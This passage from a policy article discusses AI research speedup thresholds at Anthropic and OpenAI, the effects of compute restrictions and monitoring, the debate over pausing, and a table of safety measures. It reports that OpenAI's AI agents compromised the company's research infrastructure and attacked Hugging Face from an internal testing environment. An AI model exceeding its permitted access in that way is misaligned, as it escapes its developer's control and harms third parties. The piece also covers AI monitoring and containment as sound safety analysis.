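A fivefold pace is much more demanding than a twofold one. If software and computing power have equal weight and computing power grows normally, software would have to improve nine times as fast and researchers would have to work about 80 times as fast. A safeguard that takes twelve months would then span five years of progress at the baseline pace. OpenAI's threshold has a stronger consequence, because under its April 2025 framework the company would halt further development at the critical level until it had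 specified adequate safeguards.

#### Why Anthropic uses a doubling

In October 2024, Anthropic already used two years of progress in one year as a yardstick, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024. A doubling is large enough to stand out from ordinary variation between years, and it comes long before AI does all the research, so a threshold based only on full automation could come too late. METR (2026) similarly argued that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

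No particular danger begins at a speedup of exactly 2, though, and nobody can measure the speedup well enough to tell 1.8 from 2.2. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speedup was below 2. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

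On 2 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company already had. On 9 November, Anthropic published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The next day, it filed an amendment saying that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen from current ones.

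Relying on expectations is sensible because the evidence arrives late. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check the forecasts behind the decision. Zinner points out that the filing does not name the future models or give the size or date of the acceleration Anthropic expects.

#### What follows from crossing it

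Crossing the threshold does not commit Anthropic to slowing down. Its plan for that stage includes recording all critical AI development work and using AI to watch for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also includes ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests, and risk reports with external review. Zinner notes that the policy has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

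Most of these measures also make sense at a speedup of 1.5 times, so a company gains little by waiting for proof of a doubling. If crossing that threshold triggered an expensive step, such as delaying the next large training run, the exact multiplier would matter more, and so would having someone outside the company measure it.

### What happened when OpenAI restricted a model

OpenAI has published unusually detailed data on how restrictions affect research. On 20 July 2026, it found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down a service used in training, restored it with tighter controls and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. On 7 August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure systems because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

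In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent the following week. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

The restriction kept a potentially dangerous model out of less secure systems, as intended. But a government could not rely on a similar rule to slow AI research, because researchers would use their computers for models the rule did not cover. The government would have to limit total computing power, the size of training runs or the pace of improvement.

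The data cover one week at one company, and the replacement work may have been less valuable. Over a longer period, researchers might run out of good alternatives, or learn to make them almost as useful. OpenAI suggests that people who discuss the pace of AI should also consider how best to use the computing power that new controls free up. If a company gave all of it to safety research, one restriction could both slow AI progress and speed up safety work.

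Monitoring slows research much less. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored work. If that reduced the computing power for all experiments by a sixth, an overall multiplier of 2 would fall to about 1.87, a loss of three to four weeks of progress a year. The true loss is probably smaller, since the company does not monitor every kind of experiment.

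### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument against planning around rapid acceleration comes from the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The essay distinguishes between improving AI methods, turning them into useful products, and adopting those products, which takes decades. It argues that most benefits and harms come with adoption, so faster research does not speed up AI's effects on the world by the same amount. Electricity and computers followed this pattern.

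"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, meaning measures that limit damage whatever causes it, such as better cybersecurity and public health. It opposes drastic attempts to restrict who can build powerful AI, which it argues would concentrate power and make society more fragile. A later guide to the paper's view adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

But a research speedup can cause harm before any customer adopts the resulting AI systems, because developers use their own models first. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an internal testing environment. Slow adoption by hospitals or banks doesn't protect against an AI system that its developer can't contain.

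Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this was a security failure that ordinary security measures can fix, and OpenAI did respond with isolation, monitoring and fewer access rights. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest if the speedup is bounded, because a company can then catch up by starting work earlier and designing for better models. It weakens if the multiplier keeps rising, because the part of every project that takes a fixed amount of time then spans more and more AI progress.

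The two sides agree on several points about safety despite their different forecasts. In a joint essay in *Asterisk* magazine in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with members of the AI Futures Project that alignment is unsolved, and both sides supported transparency, auditing and reporting. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

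### The case for pausing or pacing now

Lifland and colleagues think it is urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development. They expect AI in 2027 that can replace the best human researchers, and they do not believe companies are on track to align it. If a misaligned system then directed the development of its successors, the misalignment would become much harder to fix. They would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

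Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a pause in AI development but wants to slow it down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, limits on speed to prevent full self-improvement, and control of the overall pace. He argues that stopping is infeasible, that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when he wrote this, and rules on pace could protect its lead. His argument should be judged on its merits, but governments shouldn't let him decide how fast is safe.

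The arithmetic helps to show what pacing would have to achieve. If a fixed twelve-month safeguard has to be ready within 12 baseline months of progress, companies could stop improving their models for part of the year:

pause needed = 12 × (1 − 1/m) months

That is four months at a 1.5-times speedup, six at 2 times and eight at 3 times. They could instead hold progress to its old pace all year. A two-week pause like OpenAI's is too short to close such a gap, but it may be long enough to fix a specific weakness.

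Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, but Kahn reports that Pachocki sees one good reason to keep developing more capable models quickly: people will need them to build defences. However, safety researchers could still use their existing AI systems during a pause in training. If those systems double the speed of safety research, researchers could do a year's worth of it in a six-month pause. The argument for continuing therefore depends on how much better the next models would be at defence, and on whether rivals or criminals would get similar models anyway.

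Competition is the harder objection to a pause. If only American companies paused for six months, they would lose most of their average seven-month lead over Chinese developers, or fall behind if those developers have also sped up. This objection is weaker if a rival can steal the model, because a lead is then worth less. An agreement among only a few companies would prevent a race between the closest competitors, but a pause of many months would probably require China to take part.

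### Choosing measures

The right safety measures depend on both the size of the multiplier and whether it is growing. If the multiplier is constant, a safety team can work out how far ahead to design and then keep up, but if it grows, the team will always plan less far ahead than it needs to.

Suppose the part of the multiplier above 1 grows 1.75-fold every six months. A twelve-month project that starts at a multiplier of 1.5 then covers 23 baseline months, almost as many as at a constant 2. One that starts at 2 covers 34, almost as many as at a constant 3.

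Companies have good reason to prepare for the speedup multiplier to grow. METR saw no strong diminishing returns, and experts have recently underestimated the pace. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If the multiplier doesn't grow, a company that prepared for growth will have spent too much on safety, but one that wrongly assumes a constant multiplier may have no time left. Since one measurement can't show whether the multiplier is growing, outsiders should measure it at least every six months.

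Companies should also decide in advance what would make them slow down. A company that waits until it has a model that warrants slowing down will have strong commercial reasons to set the conditions too high. Legislators can also save time by passing rules ahead of time that take effect when the pace or a model's abilities reach a certain level.

The table assumes that important safeguards are still missing and that the models under development could cause serious harm without them. Its measures are in addition to those that apply at any speedup. The testing intervals are set so that, at the starting multiplier, each one covers as much progress as six months at the baseline pace.

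| Overall multiplier | Baseline months in a twelve-month project | Justified measures |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 12 or more | Monitor AI agents, isolate test systems, measure the pace from outside, protect model weights, agree conditions for slowing down |
| 1.5, constant | 18 | Start fixed-time work earlier and test every four months |
| 1.5, growing | 23 | Design safeguards for models two baseline years ahead and negotiate limits on pace |
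| 2, constant | 24 | Test every three months and delay the most capable models until their safeguards are ready |
| 2, growing | 34 | Limit the pace across leading companies and prepare an international pause |
| 3, constant | 36 | Test every two months and limit the pace until fixed-time safeguards catch up |
| 3, growing | 56 | Pause training of more capable models, with international checks if possible |
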